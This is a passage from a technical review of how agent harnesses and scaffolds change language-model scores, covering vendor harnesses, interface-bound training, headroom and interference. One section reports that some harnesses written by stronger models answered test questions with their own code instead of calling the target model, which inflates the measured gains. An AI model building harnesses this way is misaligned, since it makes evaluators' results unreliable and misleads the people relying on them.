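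A model can also be sensitive to the choice of harness without benefiting from it. Qwen's results varied so much because two harnesses hurt it, which doesn't show that weak models need more structure. Strong models were sensitive too on a stricter measure, the share of tasks completed in full, which varied across harnesses by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.5 for GLM-5.3.

### How training can tie a model to an interface

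An agent trained inside a harness practises using particular tool names and formats while learning to solve tasks. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) separated these two skills, calling them interface competence and task competence. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on successful runs by the 32-billion-parameter version, then tested it on tasks that require function calls over several turns.

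Training only on native function calls raised the small model's score with that format from 44.6% to 53.8%, but its score with calls written as JSON fell from 33.5% to 0.1%. It presumably kept its ability to solve the tasks, since it still solved them with native calls.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the model could learn the two skills from different examples. In "harness rehearsal", the instruction lists the exact operations to perform, so the examples teach the format but little about how to solve a task. The table gives scores with native function calls after each kind of training.

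| Training examples | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 44.6% |
| Solved tasks in two other formats | 8.5% |
| Rehearsal with native calls | 32.5% |
| Both | 58.8% |

Each kind of training alone lowered the score, but the combination raised it by 14 points. The model evidently learned something useful from the solved tasks but could apply it only after it was also trained on the right format.

Larger open models show similar effects. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested models with 30 to 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified. One model, fine-tuned on OpenHands runs, solved 49.7% of tasks in OpenHands but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Its base model solved 25.2% and 14.0%, so the training also helped in the unfamiliar harness, but much less. Another fine-tuned model, SWE-Lego, solved 8.4% in OpenCode, compared with 18.4% for its base model, because OpenCode couldn't parse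 most of its tool calls. Training on several formats reduced such losses in one harness but not in two others.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less harm than fine-tuning on recorded runs. When Lee and colleagues trained a model this way on medical-record tasks with a single interface, its score with that interface rose from 36% to 60%, and its scores with three other interfaces stayed level or rose. Most of this evidence comes from small models, so it shows that training can produce differences between model families, but not that training caused the differences between Claude and GPT.

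Developers can also train a model on varied tools and formats. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model performed well across harnesses and credits this variety in its training data. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, however, the same model scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Varied training may therefore reduce a model's dependence on its harness without removing it.

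### Do models work best in their vendor's harness?

If differences between model families came mainly from practice with the vendor's harness, models should do best in that harness. Claude scored exceptionally well with Claude Code on the research-reproduction tasks, so Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may improve the two together, but they say their data can't confirm it.

Scores vary more between harnesses for some models than for others. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses tested. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Leaderboard entries aren't a controlled comparison, so other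 differences in set-up may contribute to that gap.

The results from Li and colleagues are less clear. The table compares each vendor's harness with the four others, in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Vendor's harness | Average of the others | Best of the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
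| GPT-6 Astra, TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

Codex never gave GPT its best score, and Claude Code gave Claude its best score on only two benchmarks. Li and colleagues conclude that a vendor's harness isn't reliably the best choice. However, they compare it with the best of four other harnesses, and one of the four could score higher by chance. Claude Code scored 5 to 8 points above the average of the other four on every benchmark, while Codex stayed within 2 points of it. An advantage from the vendor's harness is therefore more plausible for Claude than for GPT.

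*Harness-Bench* also gives little support for an advantage for GPT models in Codex. On the general tasks, Codex was the best harness for both DeepSeek models but for none of the three GPT-5.6 models. It was the best harness for two of the GPT models on a separate set of 26 tasks involving images and other media.

Even Claude models can gain little from running in their vendor's own harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in two other harnesses on 391 coding tasks, and no higher on the 45 hardest. With Claude Opus 5, removing either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code changed the number of hardest tasks solved by at most one, so that model, at least, doesn't seem to depend on the exact tools its vendor supplies.

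Arjmandi tested the idea directly by comparing vendors' harnesses with a neutral one on tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. With two attempts per task, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. The 95% confidence intervals allow a vendor advantage of up to 7.5 points for Claude and 6.9 for GPT, so the harnesses may not be equally good.

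Claude's overall results in the two harnesses were nearly tied because its loss on the 61 repository tasks offset its gain on the 19 contest problems. GPT-5.5 showed no such reversal and solved every contest problem in both harnesses. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test.

Anthropic's harness most clearly helped Claude finish on time. Claude reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs with the neutral harness and in one run with Anthropic's. In 11 of those 32 runs, it had already produced a correct solution but had not stopped working.

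## Why the benefit changes with capacity and can reverse

Stronger models gain less from some scaffolds, gain more from others, and sometimes do worse with them. No single cause explains all of these results. A strong model has fewer failures for a scaffold to fix, but it also follows scaffolds better. It may already have learned in training what the scaffold tells it to do, and extra text or fixed steps may cause it to fail on problems it would otherwise have solved.

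### Too few failures left to fix

If a scaffold fixes the same share of every model's failures, it adds fewer percentage points as the baseline rises. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects SWE-bench Verified scores that come close to this pattern. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Claude models solved in mini-SWE-agent and in Anthropic's scaffold.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic's scaffold | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
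| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.7 | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4/4.5 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 4.1 | 18% |

The gain fell by more than half, but the share of failures removed fell only slightly. Having fewer failures left to fix can therefore explain most of the decline, although the scores come from different reports rather than a controlled comparison. On the same benchmark, Hu and colleagues found that more elaborate harnesses scored about 10 to 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with weaker models, and that the gap was smaller with stronger ones.

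If headroom is the cause, the gain should be larger again on harder tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). This gain of 9.5 points is more than twice the gain in the last row of the table, but both gains remove about 18% of the failures. The match may be partly luck, since the two baselines used different scaffolds.

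Headroom limits how much a model can gain, but models with similar headroom can gain very different amounts. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long inputs, compared several harnesses with asking the model directly. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 9.5% and 10% when asked directly, but each model's best harness added 33 points for GLM and only 15 for Gemini. Weaker models still tended to gain more. Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% to 38.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 60% to 68%. These figures probably overstate every model's gain somewhat, because they use whichever harness scored best for that model.

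### Too little ability to use the scaffold

A model can't benefit from a scaffold that it can't follow. This predicts that gains rise with capacity, as they did when ReAct hurt the smaller PaLM models and slightly helped the largest. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, found the same pattern with three harnesses for ALFWorld:

- The basic harness described each tool in one line.
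- The middle one also listed, after every step, the tools that the game would accept.
- The fullest one added detailed advice on using each tool and a reminder of what the agent was carrying.

All three models did better with more information, and GPT-5 mini gained more than Qwen2.5 3B or 7B. On tasks that involve two objects, GPT-5 mini rose from 17.1% with the basic harness to 61.0% with the fullest. The Qwen models scored zero on these tasks in most set-ups, although they had the most room to improve. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because GPT-5 mini comes from another developer and ran at high reasoning effort.

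Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude models differ in how well they use the same memory scaffold, which lets them summarise their own context during a long search. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its budget for summarising. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models are better at research in general, but Sonnet's flat score suggests that its summaries didn't help it much.

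Anthropic describes Claude playing the game Pokémon with the ability to save notes to files. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town and had saved 31 files, two of them with nearly the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had 10 files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges.

### A simple model of gains and losses

A short formula shows how headroom and the ability to follow a scaffold can combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Let *A* be the model's success rate without the scaffold and *f* the chance that it follows the scaffold. When the model does follow it, the scaffold repairs a share *r* of the failures and spoils a share *h* of the successes. Then

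gain = *f* × [(1 − *A*)·*r* − *A*·*h*]

This is the keep-and-repair formula for self-critique with *f* added. The table uses *r* = 0.30 and *h* = 0.05 throughout and gives results per 100 tasks.

| Model and tasks | *A* | *f* | Repaired | Spoiled | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.1 | +5.3 |
| Middling model | 0.4 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 1.6 | +12.8 |
| Strong model | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
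| Strong model, harder tasks | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | +12.5 |

The small model fails most often but rarely follows the scaffold. The strong model always follows it but has few failures to repair and many successes that the scaffold can turn into failures. Harder tasks lower *A*, so the same scaffold helps the strong model instead of hurting it. The break-even point is *A* = *r* / (*r* + *h*), or about 86%. It doesn't depend on *f*, so following the scaffold more often makes a gain or loss larger but can't turn one into the other.

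Two results with strong models resemble the last two rows. In Starace's GAIA test, planner-actor-rater slightly lowered Opus 4.7's score on the easier level and raised it substantially on the harder one in the robust slice, though different tools may explain part of the gain. Rodionov tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose agent scored lower than one with a harness designed for these games. The harness prescribed how to organise the work but supplied no extra rules or solutions. Giving the general-purpose agent only the harness's automatic restart after a lost game closed roughly 34–60% of the gap, although the agent already knew when it should restart. Rodionov didn't separate out the effect of extra computation, which may account for some of the benefit.

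Several other results don't fit the formula if *r* stays constant. If the harder tasks also lowered the middling model's success rate to 0.1, that model would gain 21.2 points, more than the strong model. Yet the strongest model gained most in Starace's harder level and in Kim, Choi and colleagues' two-object tasks. For that to happen, *r* usually has to rise with capacity as well.

The repair rate also depends on whether the scaffold addresses the failures a model has. Fan and colleagues' to-do list helped the smallest Nemotron, which often stopped too early. It didn't help the middle one, which stopped early much less often but still failed more than half its tasks. Predefined tools helped Mistral much more than they helped a Nemotron model with a similar baseline. The formula can explain this only if *r* or *f* differs between model families.

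### Harnesses that strong models write for weaker ones

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues had strong models write harnesses for weaker ones. The task was to answer questions that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Each "builder" model received 195 questions with answers and could call the weaker "target" model to test its ideas. The builder could write prompts, use different procedures for different kinds of question, or write programs that answered questions directly. The researchers then ran the finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions.

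The main target, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 48.8% with a plain prompt, averaged over four question sets. All 57 harnesses raised its score, to an average of 76.3%. The best of these, written by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% with a plain prompt. A harness designed by people reached 93.9%. GPT-5.4-mini also gained 17 to 22 points from harnesses it wrote itself, but those written by stronger models added more.

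Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger target. The table shows average accuracy with a plain prompt and with these builders' harnesses.

| Question set | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BigToM (what a character who did or didn't see a change will think or do) | 50% → 89% | 49% → 92% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about other people's beliefs) | 57% → 73% | 82% → 77% |
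| MMToM-QA (goals and beliefs inferred from actions) | 41% → 70% | 75% → 84% |
| MuMA-ToM (several people's goals and beliefs) | 47% → 71% | 98% → 96% |
| Average | 49% → 75% | 76% → 87% |

The weaker model gained 26 points and the stronger one 11 (1.15 and 0.75 in log-odds). BigToM is the best test of why, because both models started near 50% on it and gained about the same amount. This suggests that the weaker model gained more overall because it had more headroom, rather than because of some other weakness. Headroom and gain had a correlation of 0.75 across all combinations of builder, target and question set, but the data contain only eight different baselines, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

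The harnesses lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. Qian and colleagues found that their eight strongest harnesses corrected, on average, 83% of GPT-5.4-mini's wrong answers and spoiled 7% of its right ones. At those rates, a harness raises a model's score only if its baseline accuracy is below about 92%, which fits Gemini's loss on MuMA-ToM from a baseline of 98%.

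Gemini's loss on Hi-ToM doesn't fit this explanation, since its baseline was only 82%. With harnesses, both target models scored between 73% and 77% on that set. The builders' procedures may have been only about that accurate and so replaced better answers from Gemini.

### How much of the gain came from code

Many of the harnesses answered some questions with code instead of calling the target model. In the runs that recorded the source of each answer, code produced about 94% of the answers on BigToM, 51% on Hi-ToM, 44% on MMToM-QA and 36% on MuMA-ToM. Harnesses that answered more questions with code were more accurate. The correlation was 0.72, so the share of questions answered by code accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy between these runs.

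One harness written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered nearly every question with code, so its score of 87.9% measures that code and shows almost nothing about GPT-5.4-mini. A result like this would make weak models appear to benefit most from scaffolds, because the same code would replace poor answers from a weak model but good answers from a strong one.

The data don't show exactly how many points came from code, because strong builders tended to write more code and may also have written better prompts. When Qian and colleagues compared all 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, those with a program that solved questions directly averaged only 2.6 points more than the rest.

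Some of the gain may come from replacing a poor prompt. MMToM-QA questions have two possible answers, so GPT-5.4-mini's 41% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Every harness made the model answer in a format the software could read.

These aren't agent tasks. The target answers one question at a time, all the information is in the text, and the stories follow patterns regular enough to program. An agent that repairs unfamiliar software has to gather information as it works, and its decisions are harder to write into code.

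### Duplication of learned behaviour

A scaffold may also lose its value because the model has learned to do the same thing without it. If so, the benefit should fall after training, even at the same model size. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B before and after it learned from a harness.

On the classification tasks, the harness retrieves similar examples with known labels, and the model drafts an answer. The harness then retrieves some examples that share the draft's label and some that don't, and the model decides again. During training, the model learned to answer from the question alone as it would with this help. The table shows percentage scores for classifying criminal charges (LawBench) and types of chemical reaction (USPTO).

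| Qwen3-8B | LawBench | USPTO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training, alone | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Before training, with harness | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| After training, alone | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| After training, with harness | 68.4 | 83.6 |

The harness helped before training and hurt afterwards. The trained model made few errors on USPTO, so having little room to improve could explain part of the reversal there. It explains less on LawBench, where the trained model still had plenty of room to improve.

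The results don't show that the model absorbed the whole harness. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same USPTO questions, without the harness, reached 90.0%, so nearly all of the improvement there could come from practice at the task. After training with the harness, the model often cited past cases in its reasoning even though its prompt no longer contained any, so it had learned a style of argument rather than a way of looking up real examples.

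*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) looked for duplication in long agent runs. The agents had 24 hours for each task from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. With GLM 5.2, a single coding agent with a few simple tools earned a medal in 62.5% of competitions. The best of four elaborate harnesses, which included search trees and teams of agents, earned one in 47.1%. An elaborate harness scored higher on average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and that difference could be due to chance.

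The extra structure was unnecessary, apparently because the single agent already did what the elaborate harnesses require. Its records show that it tried unusual methods and then refined its best ones. Brilliantov and colleagues attribute this behaviour to training for agent work, though the records can't show where it came from. The harness still had to let the model run code and edit files, instead of only writing a program for other software to run. This had the largest effect they measured, and even Gemma benefited.

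Results from earlier tests also fit the duplication explanation. Built-in reasoning reduced the benefit of Reflexion, and adding the word "Wait" after an error made little difference to models that were already reasoning.

### Interference from longer prompts and fixed steps

A scaffold can lower a model's score even when the model has plenty of room to improve. In *LongHarness Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 44% of questions correctly on a task of finding an unusual memo. OpenCode cut this to 10%, while mini-SWE-agent raised it to 100%. But on a constraint-solving task, mini-SWE-agent lowered the model's score from 58% to 42%. The same harness can therefore help or hurt the same model depending on the task. The two harnesses differ in too many ways to show which part lowered the scores.

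Tests that change one part at a time give clearer evidence. Barbaste and colleagues cite a test of a coding harness that software had gradually improved. Its tools, long-term memory and control code each raised success by 2.2 to 5.6 points, while its system prompt alone lowered success by 2.3 points. Brilliantov and colleagues found that three of their agents running in parallel had about the same medal rate (52.4%) as one agent (55.7%). When the agents could also message each other, the rate dropped to 33.3%, so the messages probably caused most of the drop from the single-agent rate.

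Interference can hurt strong models more even if they are no more sensitive to it. In the illustrative formula, the number of spoiled answers is *A*·*h*, so it grows with the success rate *A* when *h* is constant. Strong models may also follow a bad instruction more faithfully, as Khan suggested for GPT-5.

### Mismatch with the interface learned in training

A model trained with particular tools and formats may do worse in a different harness, regardless of its general ability. If so, training it in another harness can reverse which harness works better. *Orchard* (2026) reports such a reversal for coding models trained on runs from either OpenHands or mini-SWE-agent. The models solved 53.5–57.9% of tasks in the harness used for training, but only 19.0–28.0% in the other one.

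Adding better guidance after training may not help much either. Kim, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with their basic ALFWorld harness, then tested it with the two more informative ones. With one of the two training methods, it scored 20.7 and 22.5 points lower than versions trained with those harnesses throughout.

They also renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into five. A model trained with the basic harness then got the format wrong in 81% of its calls, often by inventing a tool name similar to an old one. For a model trained with the fullest harness, the figure was 4%. Detailed instructions during training can therefore make a model more adaptable.

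### Will training absorb scaffolds?

Some developers expect most scaffolds to become unnecessary. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) predicts that models will keep learning to do what the harness does, and that engineers will delete the parts that become redundant. The remaining parts would mainly help people direct their attention. ReAct already fits this account, since reasoning between actions began as a prompt and is now part of many models' training.

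McAteer argues that a loop only amplifies what a model can already do. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of completing a 20-step task without an error. Early autonomous agents failed for this reason, and the same kind of loop became useful once models were reliable enough.

Anthropic's experience supports part of the forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added resets that cleared the context. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets became unnecessary. Anthropic recommends retesting whether such fixes are needed with each new model. Freehand's results with the strongest models also suggest that some fixed workflows are no longer useful.

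However, there may be limits to how much a model can absorb. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) give the mathematical example of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. Checking one link takes one lookup. An external program that repeats this lookup and keeps a list of the points it has reached can solve the problem for *N* points with at most *N*² lookups.

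A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, has a fixed number of layers. Gai and colleagues prove that such a model can't solve every case by itself if its chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, and doesn't rule out a solution with a longer chain of thought.

Their experiments follow the same pattern. They put Qwen3-1.7B in a harness that generates many solutions to a competition problem and combines them in stages. With 85 calls per problem, the model scored 43.6%, compared with about 31% on its own. Training the same model on records of these runs raised its unaided score only to about 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training did better than the smaller model in its harness. In tests with tiny models on puzzles, a model could match its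 teacher if the harness was simpler.

This is evidence against the idea that a model of a given size can absorb any harness, but it doesn't show that scaffolds will stay useful as models grow. Gai and colleagues turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning, and their theory suggests that longer reasoning could close some of the gap. They trained on recorded runs, and reinforcement learning might work better.

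Prompts that tell a model to reason, plan or check its work seem the most likely to become redundant, because training can teach these habits directly. Elaborate search may stay useful for longer, especially for small models or on problems that need more reasoning than fits in one response. Tools that supply new information should remain useful, since training can't teach a model the contents of a file it hasn't read. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between a way of reasoning, which a model can learn, and live access to outside tools.

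Current benchmarks give mixed evidence on how much scaffolds still matter. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models attempted 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and differences between tasks 32%. But one model, Inkling, lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in the PI scaffold. Claude Code also added 9.5 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score on the original SWE-bench Pro, more than the 4.9-point spread between six leading models in a single standardised scaffold.

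*ReCreate* (2026) reports that one model solved 184 coding issues with at least one of five scaffolds, but only 147 with the best single scaffold. It describes the other 37 as failures that a better scaffold could fix. Some of them probably reflect chance, because the model would also solve more issues over five runs with one scaffold than in a single run.

Developers may also keep parts of a harness that don't raise success rates. Anthropic recommends dedicated tools for actions that are hard to undo, so the harness can ask the user to confirm first. A more capable model may need fewer of these interruptions, but the user still decides how much authority to give it.
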